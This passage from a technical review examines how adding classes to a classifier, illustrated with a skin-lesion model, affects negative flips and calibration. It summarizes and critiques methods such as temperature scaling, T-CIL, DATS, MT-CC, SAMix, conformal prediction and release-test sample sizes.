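so every old class gains a factor of $e^k$ against every new one. The factor is 2.72 at $k=1$, 4.48 at $k=1.5$ and 54.6 at $k=4$.

If the scores are calibrated with the bias, removing it makes the model overconfident in old classes wherever a new class is a real possibility. For a lesion that is equally likely to be a mole or a dermatofibroma, the confidence in "mole" without the bias is $e^k/(1+e^k)$. At $k=4$ that is 0.982, so the system acts on a diagnosis that is wrong half the time. The next table assumes an acceptance threshold of 0.9 and only two possible classes, one old and one new.

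| Bias removed | Lowest true probability at which the system acts on the old class | Lowest true probability at which it acts on the new class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 76.8% | 96.1% |
| 1.5 | 66.8% | 97.6% |
| 4 | 14.2% | 99.8% |

The real effect is probably smaller. The distillation terms pull the model's plain logits towards those of two models trained without a bias, so the biased scores aren't necessarily calibrated. Ricci and colleagues measured error and flips but not calibration, so their results don't show how large the effect is. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number, can't in general undo a shift that applies only to new classes.

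Removing the bias can also be the right correction if new classes are rarer in use than in training. Suppose the network trains on equal numbers of moles, melanomas, keratoses and dermatofibromas, so the odds against dermatofibroma are 3 to 1. If 2% of the lesions in the clinic are dermatofibromas, the odds there are 49 to 1. The model's odds against dermatofibroma should rise by a factor of 49/3, or 16.3, so $k=\ln 16.3=2.79$. This assumes that each kind of lesion looks the same as in training and that the old classes keep their relative frequencies. A hospital that relies on a threshold could choose $k$ from these frequencies instead of minimising flips.

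### Preserving decisions without old images

A hospital that has deleted its old images can't use Margin Preserving Training as tested. Zhu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *From Joint Risk to Decision Invariance*, propose a constraint for that situation, called decision-preserving regularization. They run each new-class image through the old and the updated feature network, and score both sets of features with the old classifier. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in the logit of old class $i$, and $K$ the number of old classes. The penalty covers the change in the gap between every pair of old classes, and it simplifies to

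$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i<j}(\delta_i-\delta_j)^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K}(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average change. If the old logits move from 4, 1 and 0 to 3, 1 and 0, the penalty is 0.67. If all three fall by 3, it is zero, so a new class can still win, as it can under the distillation loss of Li and Hoiem.

In practice, Zhu and colleagues apply the penalty to the features. At most $K-1$ directions in feature space separate the $K$ old classes, and the old classifier's weights determine which ones. The method penalises movement along those directions 50 times as strongly as movement along the rest. With 20 old classes and 512 features, at least 493 directions remain almost unpenalised and available for learning. With more than 512 old classes, there may be no such directions left, which Zhu and colleagues list as a limitation.

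A separate step sets the boundary between old and new classes after the features have changed. For each old class, the updater stores the average and covariance of its features. It uses new-class images to estimate how the features have moved, then shifts the stored averages and covariances to match. It then draws artificial old-class features from Gaussian distributions and trains one classifier on these and the real new-class features. The approach assumes that old features move in the same way as new ones and that a Gaussian describes each class well. It avoids keeping patients' photographs but doesn't save space, because one class's statistics take up about as much storage as 170 CIFAR images.

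Zhu and colleagues compared the method with a penalty of the same total strength that treats all directions equally. They tested both on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, adding 20 classes at a time. They held the old classifier fixed and allowed only old classes as answers. After each update, the model trained with the method misclassified 3.97% of the images it had previously classified correctly, compared with 6.02% under the uniform penalty. These figures exclude flips to new classes, so they aren't comparable with the negative flip rates above.

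With all classes allowed, accuracy averaged 49.56% on old classes and 52.57% on new ones. The uniform penalty did 1.09 points better on old classes and 2.57 points worse on new ones. Much of this difference comes from how each method balances old-class accuracy against new-class accuracy. The mean of the two accuracies was 51.06% with all classes allowed and 50.87% for the uniform penalty at its best strength.

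The choice of directions matters, since replacing the chosen directions with random ones lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-100 in ten stages from 51.04% to 46.42%. In the main comparison, the method reached 51.31%, against 50.60% for the best earlier method. Its lead was larger on Tiny-ImageNet, at 40.36% against 35.40%. Zhu and colleagues call the final training of the classifier "calibration", but they report only accuracy, so its effect on confidence is unknown.

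### Memory, data and capacity

Average accuracy often hides intransigence, the failure to learn new classes well. *PASS++* (2024) reports that SSRE, a method with good average accuracy on CIFAR-100, was right on only 44.32% of images from the last five classes it learned, compared with 78.80% for PASS++. *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) found that most methods favoured stability so heavily that the features they learned from the first classes were at least as effective as their final features.

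A few stored images can help a great deal. Chaudhry and colleagues taught a network the MNIST digits in pairs, using weight penalties to protect what it had learned. They measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy on each pair from its earlier best, averaged over the pairs.

| Weight penalty | Stored images per old digit | Final accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| path integral | 0 | 57.6% | 0.11 | 0.80 |
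| path integral | 10 | 78.7% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| elastic weight consolidation | 0 | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| elastic weight consolidation | 10 | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Ten images per digit let the network train on old and new digits together, which removed most of the intransigence. Forgetting rose, perhaps partly because the network had barely learned some digits without these images and so had little to forget.

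Keeping much more old data can again make new classes harder to learn. In *Forget Forgetting* (Cho, Moon and colleagues, 2025), forgetting fell as the exemplar memory grew, but accuracy on new classes generally fell too. The last of ten stages on CIFAR-100 brings 5,000 new images. These make up 74% of the training data when 20 images are stored per old class, but only 10% when all the old images are kept, so training pushes the network less strongly away from its existing weights.

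Restarting from fresh weights before each stage solved this problem but requires full retraining. Cho and colleagues instead reset only the weights that contribute least to learning and average the weights during training. They report that this costs a quarter to a third as much as leading methods. Storage is cheaper than computation, since a terabyte costs less than $25 a month while a machine with eight high-end processors costs over $30 an hour.

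Larger models can ease the conflict between learning new classes and retaining old ones if the extra capacity goes to the new classes. Changing a network's shape without enlarging it mostly trades one against the other. *Rethinking the Stability-Plasticity Trade-off in Continual Learning from an Architectural Perspective* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with about 11 million weights each on 100 ImageNet classes. An 18-layer network averaged 86.41% on new classes and lost 35.76 points to forgetting by the end, while a wider 10-layer network averaged 83.44% and lost 33.16 points.

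Lu and colleagues therefore use two smaller networks. A deep, narrow one learns the new classes with no constraint to protect the old ones, and a wide, shallow one copies what the first learned while a standard method protects the old classes. The reference model in Margin Preserving Training has a similar role. The two-network design improved on the existing methods they tested while using up to 87% fewer weights, so how an updater divides capacity can matter more than the total amount.

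Another option is to grow the network, as *NORACL* (2026) does by adding hidden units when new inputs require them. It proves that, for randomly generated inputs, the old weights stay fixed, only the new units learn the new tasks, and the hidden layer grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Real images share features, so new learning may be less cleanly separated from the old weights. Even with perfect separation, the new logits would need the limit described earlier.

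## Measurements of calibration after classes are added

Experiments on update constraints usually measure accuracy or negative flips, so they don't test whether predictions made with 0.95 confidence are still right 95% of the time. A few studies have measured how well calibrated a classifier remains as it learns new classes. Most also try to correct its confidence scores after training.

Li and colleagues ran the first of these comparisons in 2024, on four benchmarks. Three add classes in stages: MNIST digits, CIFAR-100 photographs, and EuroSAT, which contains satellite images of ten types of land. In the fourth, a network receives screens from five Atari games, one game after another, and predicts the move a trained game-playing program chose. The list of moves never changes, so this benchmark tests a change of data rather than the addition of classes.

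The table compares three ways of training a network in stages: ordinary training, replay, which mixes stored old examples into each new stage, and DER++, which also makes the network reproduce the logits it gave those examples when they were stored. It shows the ECE after the last stage, before any repair, and includes a network that learned everything at once for comparison.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT | Atari |
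|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary training in stages | 70.31% | 72.44% | 76.57% | 34.60% |
| replay | 3.77% | 38.42% | 11.07% | 48.94% |
| DER++ | 1.96% | 36.45% | 11.29% | 12.51% |
| everything at once | 4.53% | 14.60% | 4.45% | 2.20% |

Methods that reduce forgetting also improve calibration in most cases, but calibration error remains large on the harder benchmarks. The replay network classified 40.39% of CIFAR-100 images correctly. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was close to 79%.

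### Temperature scaling

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one fitted number $T$ after training:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence and one below 1 raises it. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted label doesn't change. After the update in the running example, the mole has logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the old classes and 2 for dermatofibroma, and the model predicts "mole" with confidence 0.831. At $T=2$ the logits become 2, 0.5, 0 and 1, and the confidence drops to 0.579. At $T=0.5$ it rises to 0.979.

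The updater chooses the temperature $T$ by minimising the average of $-\ln p_y$ over labelled examples that the model has not trained on, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. A confident mistake that gives the true class a probability of 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, while a right answer at 0.99 has a loss of 0.01. A model that makes many confident mistakes therefore gets a high temperature.

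Li and colleagues tested temperature scaling and four other repairs. Vector scaling multiplies each class's logit by its own fitted number and adds a fitted constant, and matrix scaling lets each output depend on all the logits. Both can change the predicted class. Entropy regularisation penalises the network during training for concentrating its probability on one class. Replayed Calibration, their own method, keeps a small store of held-out old examples and fits any of the three scaling methods on these together with the new ones.

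For the replay network on CIFAR-100, the results were:

| Repair | Examples used to fit it | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.39% | 38.42% |
| entropy regularisation | – | 40.36% | 39.31% |
| temperature scaling | new | 23.22% | 23.72% |
| temperature scaling | old and new | 15.26% | 14.63% |
| vector scaling | new | 35.00% | 50.11% |
| vector scaling | old and new | 46.82% | 26.04% |
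| matrix scaling | new | 34.73% | 49.76% |
| matrix scaling | old and new | 46.42% | 27.12% |

Temperature scaling can't reduce accuracy by itself. It did so indirectly here because Li and colleagues kept the fitted temperature when they began the next stage of training, which changed what the network learned. Anyone updating a classifier can avoid this by training at the usual temperature and applying the fitted one only when the deployed model makes predictions.

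The fourth row also shows that a classifier with a low ECE can still be of little use. That network has the lowest ECE in the table, but it misclassifies about 85% of images. Its average confidence can't have been above about 30%, so an operator with a 90% threshold would have to refer most cases to a person.

Replayed Calibration did better on EuroSAT, where, combined with vector scaling, it cut the replay network's ECE from 11.07% to 4.70% and raised accuracy from 80.57% to 84.95%. Adding the old examples improved calibration in 34 of Li and colleagues' 36 comparisons and slightly worsened it in one MNIST and one Atari experiment, although they write that it always helped.

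### Why new-class examples mislead

Whoever updates the model can easily set aside examples of the new classes before training. But a model that has just learned those classes is usually more accurate on them than on the old ones, so a temperature that suits the new classes is too low for the old ones.

Suppose only two classes are plausible for each image, and the larger logit always leads by 4.5, which gives a confidence of 0.989. The model is right on 95% of new-class images and 70% of old-class images. The best temperature brings the confidence down to the accuracy on whatever examples the updater used:

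| Examples used to fit the temperature | $T$ | Confidence | Error on old classes | Error on new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new only | 1.53 | 95% | 25 points too high | none |
| old and new equally | 2.90 | 82.5% | 12.5 points too high | 12.5 points too low |
| old only | 5.31 | 70% | none | 25 points too low |

With an acceptance threshold of 90%, the system acts on every case when it uses the temperature fitted to new examples, and it is wrong on 30% of the old-class images. With either of the other temperatures, it sends every case to a doctor, including the new-class images, which the model classifies correctly 95% of the time.

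Hwang and colleagues measured this drift on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. After each stage, they compared the temperature fitted on new classes with the best temperature for test images from all the classes. The gap between the two widened over successive stages.

### T-CIL

A temperature fitted directly on the exemplar memory is far too low, because the model has already trained on those images. Hwang and colleagues' method, T-CIL, makes the stored images harder by altering their pixels:

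1. Hold back some images of the new classes, usually a few hundred, and fit a temperature on them.
2. Take the stored images of the new classes and shift each pixel by a small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction makes a chosen wrong class more likely.
3. Search for the $\epsilon$ at which these altered images produce the same temperature as the held-back ones.
4. Alter all the stored images, old and new, by that amount.
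5. Fit the final temperature on the altered images.

T-CIL can use a single $\epsilon$ for both old and new images because of how it chooses the wrong class to push each image towards. It pushes a new-class image towards the class whose average features are farthest from it, which is hard, and an old-class image towards the nearest class, which is easy. The same shift therefore causes more mistakes on old classes, where the model is less accurate. ECE on CIFAR-100 was 5.74% with this rule, compared with 15.09% when the wrong classes were chosen at random.

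The altered images are only a rough substitute for real ones. Between the fifth and tenth stages, the accuracy gap between old and new classes on real images grew from 38 to 60 points. The corresponding gap in error rates on the altered images grew from 17.8 to 43.7 points, so it followed the trend but was too small at both stages.

The main experiments used replay. Accuracy and ECE are averages, apparently over the stages, including early ones when the model had few classes to confuse.

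| Dataset | Accuracy, no images held back | Accuracy, new images held back | ECE, no repair | ECE, temperature from new classes | ECE, T-CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.61% | 65.86% | 28.16% | 23.97% | 17.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.51% | 56.25% | 27.66% | 16.28% | 5.74% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 31.95% | 31.48% | 32.56% | 19.44% | 8.12% |

Holding back new-class images lowered accuracy by at most half a point. Holding back more images gave a slightly better temperature. On CIFAR-100, increasing the number held back from 100 to 1,000 lowered ECE from 6.94% to 5.33% and accuracy from 56.97% to 56.08%.

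T-CIL also cut ECE on CIFAR-100 from 22.38% to 4.37% for a method that adds a new feature network at every stage. Results varied with WA, which rescales the new classes' logits after training to stop them from dominating. In ten stages, T-CIL cut WA's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 8.89% to 3.87% but raised it slightly on Tiny-ImageNet, from 10.97% to 11.43%. In 20 stages on Tiny-ImageNet, it raised WA's ECE from 10.06% to 19.56%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that WA's separate adjustment of the new classes conflicts with the way T-CIL alters old and new images. With EEIL, a distillation method, plain temperature scaling on new classes gave a lower ECE than T-CIL on the same dataset (13.16% compared with 15.58%). Whoever updates the classifier would therefore need some real old-class examples to check whether T-CIL had helped, even though T-CIL is meant to work without them.

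### DATS

Choosing better examples still leaves a single temperature for all classes, and the table of temperatures above shows why that may not be enough. Serra and Buettner fitted a separate temperature to each stage's held-out images and found that the best temperature varied between stages and was lower for the most recent ones. Their method, DATS, is designed to choose a suitable temperature without knowing which stage the images come from.

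Like Replayed Calibration, DATS needs a store of held-out images from every class. It averages the features of each class's images into a prototype, then measures how far each class lies from the nearest class of the newest stage. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two prototypes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A class from the newest stage gets a distance close to zero. The temperature for class $c$ is

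$$T(d_c) = T_{\text{base}} + w_c\,d_c,$$

where $d_c$ is the distance and the method fits $T_{\text{base}}$ and the weights $w_c$ on the stored images. If the base is 1.5 and the weight is 2, a distance of 0 gives a temperature of 1.5 and a distance of 0.6 gives 2.7.

In use, DATS assigns each incoming image to the nearest prototype. It then takes the most common classes, enough to cover 60% of the images, averages their distances, and applies the resulting temperature to the whole batch. In the experiments, each batch was a test set from a single stage. In a hospital, classes from different stages would arrive mixed, so a batch would get a compromise temperature, and the confidence for a mole would depend on which other lesions were in its batch. Serra and Buettner acknowledge that the method may work less well when the mix of incoming data changes a lot.

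They also changed how to measure the result. They calculate task-level ECE, which means a separate ECE for the classes of each stage, and then average these values. They also record how much the repair changes the ECE of the newest stage, and the worst change in any stage $i$:

$$\max_i\bigl(\text{ECE}_i^{\text{after}} - \text{ECE}_i^{\text{before}}\bigr).$$

A positive value means the repair made at least one stage's calibration worse. The table shows average task-level ECE after the last update, with the change for the newest stage in brackets. All methods started from the same replay-trained models.

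| Dataset | Accuracy | No repair | Replayed Calibration | T-CIL | DATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.58% | 30.77% | 12.18% (+7.68) | 12.33% (+7.34) | 8.80% (−2.31) |
| CIFAR-100 | 45.19% | 35.55% | 10.03% (+6.44) | 9.56% (+7.11) | 7.63% (−1.26) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.79% | 38.09% | 14.45% (+7.24) | 10.48% (+16.77) | 11.84% (−2.66) |
| blood cells | 77.90% | 16.47% | 9.91% (+12.53) | 10.08% (+13.31) | 9.87% (+0.21) |
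| skin lesions | 49.14% | 16.48% | 14.26% (+14.77) | 13.09% (+9.56) | 12.53% (−1.90) |

On Tiny-ImageNet, T-CIL has the lowest average ECE, but it made the newest classes' ECE nearly 17 points worse. The average doesn't show this because the other nine stages improved by about 32.5 points each. The newest classes probably became underconfident, since a temperature high enough for the weak old classes is too high for the new ones. Underconfidence is safer than overconfidence, but doctors may have to review most cases of the classes the update was meant to add.

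The two medical datasets are closer to a real update, with the rarest classes added last and an exemplar memory of only 200 images. The skin-lesion set has 10,015 images in seven classes, and the blood-cell set has 17,092 in eight. DATS barely improved on the other repairs' averages, by 0.04 points on blood cells and 0.56 on skin lesions, which is less than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.40 and 2.68 points). Its main advantage was that it left the newest classes' calibration almost unchanged or slightly better, while the other repairs made it about 10 to 15 points worse. Even so, a skin-lesion model with an accuracy of 49.14% and an ECE of 12.53% is far from ready for clinical use.

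### MT-CC

MT-CC, a method by Yun and colleagues, chooses a temperature for each prediction instead of each batch. It builds on their finding that updates inflate confidence most where the gap between the two largest logits is widest. They divided a model's predictions into ten equal groups by this gap and found the best temperature for each group. In a model that had learned CIFAR-100 all at once, the best temperature varied only from 1.98 for the narrowest gaps to 2.10 for the widest. In a model that had learned in stages, it rose from 1.58 to 3.82. The system can measure the gap without knowing the true class, so MT-CC can use it to choose a temperature.

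The inputs to MT-CC's grouping network are that gap, the total probability on the old classes, the total on the new classes, and the full list of probabilities. The network has a single layer and divides predictions into two groups, each with its own temperature. The updater splits the calibration examples in half. It trains the network and both temperatures together on one half, with a penalty for any difference between average confidence and accuracy within a group, then refits each temperature on the other half. In use, the network assigns each prediction to a group, and the system divides all the prediction's logits by that group's temperature, which leaves the predicted label unchanged.

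For calibration examples, MT-CC uses the altered images from T-CIL. With replay, ECE was:

| Dataset | Accuracy | No repair | Temperature from new classes | T-CIL | MT-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.24% | 28.51% | 24.27% | 15.34% | 10.18% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56.47% | 27.59% | 16.13% | 6.03% | 4.49% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 29.42% | 45.72% | 27.28% | 18.96% | 15.82% |

Yun and colleagues measured an ECE for T-CIL on Tiny-ImageNet that is more than twice as high as the one Hwang and colleagues reported in the T-CIL paper. Yun and colleagues stored 2,000 images, compared with 4,000 in the T-CIL paper, which may explain part of the difference.

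Yun and colleagues credit the several temperatures for the improvement. Their CIFAR-100 results suggest that the choice of examples matters more:

| Examples used for calibration | One temperature | Two temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| held-out images of new classes | 16.13% | 15.96% |
| altered images from old and new classes | 6.03% | 4.49% |

Using the altered images cut ECE by 10 to 11 points, while the extra temperature cut it by 0.2 points in one case and 1.5 in the other. Three or four groups worked no better than two, and five did slightly worse.

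Grouping images by their true stage worked less well than using the learned groups. A separate temperature for each stage gave an ECE of 5.91% on CIFAR-100, even though applying it requires knowing each image's true stage. This casts some doubt on DATS's assumption that an image's stage is the best guide to its temperature. But the two papers measure different things. Yun and colleagues appear to calculate ECE over all known classes after each update and then average it over the updates, so their figures don't show whether MT-CC made calibration worse for any one stage's classes. The average also doesn't show that ECE rose from 2.18% after the first stage to 7.97% after the tenth.

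More capable networks have less calibration error to correct. ViT-B/16 had an ECE of 6.23% on CIFAR-100 before any correction. A temperature fitted on new classes raised it to 6.44%, while MT-CC lowered it to 4.57%. A smaller network that learned all the classes at once had an ECE of just 0.87% after ordinary temperature scaling, and MT-CC did not reduce it further.

### Calibration built into training

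Someone updating a classifier can also try to prevent overconfidence. Entropy regularisation is meant to do this, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it made little difference to networks that learned in stages. *SAMix* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the training examples, building on mixup, which blends two images and their labels. An image that is 60% mole and 40% dermatofibroma gets a label in the same proportions, so the model learns to give intermediate answers.

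Ordinary mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, can make calibration worse when the blends fit the data badly, for example when one class is much more common than another. Adding classes creates this imbalance because the exemplar memory holds few images of the old classes. SAMix therefore assigns each class a fixed direction in feature space before training starts, with the directions as far apart as possible. It then trains the network to place each class's images along that class's direction, and blended images along a direction in between.

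A plain average of two directions is too short. With 100 evenly spread classes, the midpoint between two directions of length 1 has a length of only 0.70. SAMix moves along the surface of the sphere instead, which keeps the length at 1:

$$p_{\text{mix}} = \frac{\sin(\lambda\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,p_i + \frac{\sin((1-\lambda)\Omega)}{\sin\Omega}\,p_j,$$

where $\Omega$ is the angle between the directions $p_i$ and $p_j$, and $\lambda$ is the share of the first image. The blended images affect only the part of the loss that teaches new classes. A distillation term that preserves old knowledge uses the original images alone. Because all the directions are fixed at the start, the updater has to decide in advance how many classes the model may ever need.

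Dang and colleagues also propose measures of calibration and overconfidence for models that learn in stages. ECE treats a score that is too high the same as one that is too low, though only the former leads a system to act when it shouldn't. A common form of overconfidence error counts only the groups of predictions whose confidence exceeds their accuracy, and gives more weight to confident ones:

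$$\text{OE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\text{conf}_b\,\max(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b,\,0).$$

The first section compared two lesion models with the same ECE of 5 points, one wrong on 7% of its most confident predictions and the other on 15%. Unlike their ECEs, their overconfidence errors differ, at 3.35 and 4.75 points respectively. An operator can calculate overconfidence error separately for each stage's classes, as with ECE.

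Dang and colleagues report that SAMix reduces overconfidence and forgetting and raises accuracy. They did not compare it with temperature scaling because, they say, scaling only adjusts confidence after training. Someone updating a classifier who cares mainly about confidence would need that comparison and also want to know whether scaling still helps a model trained with SAMix.

### What rescaling cannot repair

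Temperature scaling, T-CIL, DATS and MT-CC can't undo a negative flip. When the mole with old logits of 4, 1 and 0 gets a dermatofibroma logit of 7, the system acts on the wrong label with a confidence of 0.950. A temperature of 3 lowers the confidence to 0.625, so a doctor sees the case, but the label is still wrong. The same temperature also sends the doctor a correctly classified mole with a logit of 7 for "mole" and 4 for "dermatofibroma". A single temperature always gives the two cases the same confidence because they have the same set of logits.

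Rescaling can also move old cases across the acceptance threshold, even when the update left their logits alone. If only two classes are plausible, a prediction reaches a threshold $t$ after scaling only if its confidence before scaling was at least

$$\frac{t^{T}}{t^{T} + (1-t)^{T}}.$$

For a threshold of 90%, this gives:

| Temperature | Confidence needed before scaling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 85.3% |
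| 1 | 90% |
| 1.5 | 96.4% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

At $T=2$, every old case with a score between 90% and 98.8% is now referred to a doctor. That is correct if the update inflated those scores. It wastes doctors' time if the model is as accurate on those cases as before and the temperature is high only because of mistakes on other classes. A temperature below 1 is riskier because the system starts acting on cases that a doctor used to check. At $T=0.8$, these are the cases with scores between 85.3% and 90%. In this two-class example, scaling by one temperature has the same effect on referrals as moving the threshold instead.

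Using several temperatures can also change how cases rank by confidence. Suppose MT-CC's two groups have temperatures of 1.6 and 3.8. In the first group, scaling lowers the confidence of a prediction with a gap of 4 between its two largest logits from 0.982 to 0.924, and the system acts on it. In the second group, scaling lowers the confidence of a prediction with a gap of 6 from 0.998 to 0.829, and the case goes to a doctor. The new order is useful if wide gaps have become less reliable, but an operator who checked the old ranking can't assume that it still holds.

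None of these studies appears to report accuracy on the old classes for predictions whose confidence exceeds a fixed acceptance threshold. The closest evidence is in charts that plot accuracy against confidence, where the top group contains predictions with confidence above 90%. Li and colleagues' charts combine old and new classes in that group, so they can't show whether predictions for the old classes became less reliable.

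A low ECE over all predictions doesn't guarantee that confidence is calibrated on the predictions a system accepts. If a model has an ECE of 4.5% and the system accepts 20% of its predictions, all of the calibration error could be in the accepted group. Average confidence in that group could then exceed accuracy by 4.5/0.20, or 22.5 points, so predictions accepted at an average confidence of 95% could be right only 72.5% of the time.

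## Tests that decide whether an update may be used

Teams usually decide whether to deploy an updated classifier by measuring its accuracy on a test set, but accuracy can hold steady while confidence becomes unreliable. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Continual Calibration*, trained language models on one task after another and tracked both accuracy and coverage, which is how often the model's set of candidate labels contains the true label. In one case, where the target coverage was 90%, coverage fell from 92% to 61% while accuracy stayed within three points of its starting level.

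### Conformal prediction

A classifier can return a set of possible labels instead of a single one. Conformal prediction is a way of deciding which labels go into the set so that it contains the true one at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, the simplest version has four steps:

1. Take $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on.
2. Record the probability that the model gives to the true class of each.
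3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest, and take the one in position $\lceil 0.9(n+1)\rceil$ as the cut-off.
4. For each new case, put every class whose probability reaches the cut-off into the set.

With 99 examples, the cut-off is the 90th highest probability. Suppose it is 0.15. The deployed model gives the mole in the running example probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the set contains only "mole". If an update adds dermatofibroma with a logit of 3, the probabilities of mole and dermatofibroma become 0.696 and 0.256, and the set contains both. With a logit of 7, the set contains only "dermatofibroma" and omits the true label, "mole". A hospital could let the system act when the set has one label and refer the case when it has several.

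The method guarantees coverage of at least 90% however badly calibrated the model is, because a poor model produces larger sets. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from the same clinic. It also applies only to the average over possible calibration samples, and with 200 examples the coverage of any one cut-off typically differs from 90% by about two points.

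An update breaks the coverage guarantee because the cut-off was computed from the old model's probabilities. New classes also break it, even without an update, because the deployed model's prediction sets can never contain them. For example, if a share $v$ of incoming cases are dermatofibromas, a class the deployed model has not learned, overall coverage falls from 90% to $0.9(1-v)$.

### Coverage in repeatedly updated language models

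Shihab and colleagues updated five language models from the Pythia, Llama-3 and Mistral families on seven sequences of classification and multiple-choice tasks, keeping the old cut-offs after each update. By the end of a sequence, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 points and accuracy by an average of 5.4 points.

Methods that protect accuracy did much less for coverage. On the most varied sequence, the larger Llama-3 model lost 8.3 points of accuracy and 33.1 points of coverage with ordinary training. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, reduced these losses to 4.1 and 28.5 points. Replaying 5% of the old data reduced them to 1.7 and 22.8 points.

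Recalibrating after the update worked far better:

| How the updater set the cut-off | Coverage lost |
|---|---|
| kept the old one | 33.1 points |
| fitted one on the latest task only | 12.8 points |
| fitted a separate temperature for each task | 11.4 points |
| fitted one on all tasks together | 5.6 points |
| fitted one per task, on 200 examples each | 1.8 points |
| fitted one per task, on 1,000 fresh examples each | 1.1 points |

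The fifth row shows the method Shihab and colleagues propose. It stores 200 labelled examples per task, never trains on them, and uses them to refit the cut-off after every update. The remaining loss of 1.8 points is about what chance alone would produce with 200 examples.

Some of the paper's evidence is weak. The model had not yet learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the paper recorded a 53-point fall in coverage on that task, after training on film reviews. Its accuracy was 30% with three possible answers, slightly worse than guessing. On the film-review task, which it had learned, coverage stayed between 89% and 91% after four of the five later updates and dropped to 75% after the other. The paper also reports that shifts in the distribution of the model's scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage loss, while changes in accuracy explained 18%. Coverage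 at a fixed cut-off is calculated from that distribution, so a close relationship was almost certain.

Coverage can also fall in two ways while accuracy holds steady. The model may give the true answer even less probability in cases it already got wrong, which makes its mistakes more confident. Or it may still choose the right answer, but with a probability below the cut-off. An operator with an acceptance threshold would worry much more about the first, but the study doesn't report how much each contributed.

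Each task in these experiments had its own list of answers, and the system was given the task for each question, so it could use that task's cut-off. A lesion classifier with added classes isn't told whether a photograph shows an old class or a new one. A single cut-off guarantees 90% coverage only on average, so it could cover 95% of moles and 40% of dermatofibromas.

The updater can instead fit one cut-off for each class, using only examples of that class, and include a class in the set when its probability reaches that cut-off. Coverage is then at least 90% for every class, without requiring the photograph's source. This method needs at least nine examples per class. With 20 examples of dermatofibroma, coverage for that class would typically be off by about six percentage points.

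### The size of the set as a measure of forgetting

If the updater refits the cut-off, coverage recovers even when the model has forgotten a great deal, because the prediction sets grow. Pitsiorlas, Jamoussi and Kountouris (2025), in *A Conformal Predictive Measure for Assessing Catastrophic Forgetting*, therefore measure forgetting by the average number of labels in the sets for old classes. They trained a small network on five classes from an image collection, then added the other five one at a time. After each update, they refitted the cut-off on held-out images of all the earlier classes and measured the average set size on test images of the same classes.

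Pitsiorlas and colleagues compared the size of the prediction sets with accuracy on the earlier classes, using distance correlation, which runs from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (the closest possible). Across four image collections and several settings, the correlation ranged from 0.18 to 0.80. It was usually higher when the network trained with elastic weight consolidation. At the lower end of that range, set size is a poor guide to accuracy, although they call the relationship strong. They don't report coverage, so we can't tell from their results whether the sets for any one old class still contained the true label often enough.

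Set size is still useful to an operator who refers every case with more than one candidate label, as an early indication of how much work the update will create for doctors. But measuring it requires the same held-out examples as counting referrals directly, and the direct count is easier to interpret.

### Monitoring confidence without labels

An easier check is to watch the average confidence after an update and investigate if it drops. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this would work for a filter that detects toxic comments. The filter was a simple classifier that received embeddings, which are lists of numbers a language model uses to summarise a text. When a developer updates the language model, the embeddings change, but the filter may stay the same.

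Sahoo and colleagues simulated such changes by perturbing the embeddings. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, about the same as guessing between two classes, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They report that 72% of the mistakes had a confidence above 80%. In the paper's chart, calibration error rises from 6.1% to 26.9% as the perturbation grows, although the figures in the text are 1.2% and 22.6%.

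The experiment perturbed the classifier's inputs but did not add classes. The filter failed at random noise of 0.02 on each of the embedding's 896 numbers. This noise has a total length of about 0.6, compared with 1 for the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about 31 degrees, not the roughly one degree the paper describes. A real update might change the embeddings much less, or in a more orderly way.

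An accuracy test on labelled examples would have caught this failure immediately. The experiment is evidence against relying on average confidence alone in any system that updates its features for a new class but keeps the old classifier on top of them.

### How many examples a release test needs

A release test checks one finished model, whereas a proof about a safe weight region covers every update that stays inside the region. The simplest release test runs the new model on the protected set, which contains held-out old-class examples that the deployed model classified correctly and accepted. The set should leave out examples whose confidence ought to fall. An example fails if the new model changes its label or lowers its confidence below the acceptance threshold.

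If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a rate of $p$ or more with 95% confidence, the updater needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For a failure rate of 0.1%, this gives 2,995. Zero failures in about 3,000 independent protected examples therefore supports a failure rate below 0.1%.

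| Failure rate to rule out | Examples needed with no failures | Examples needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

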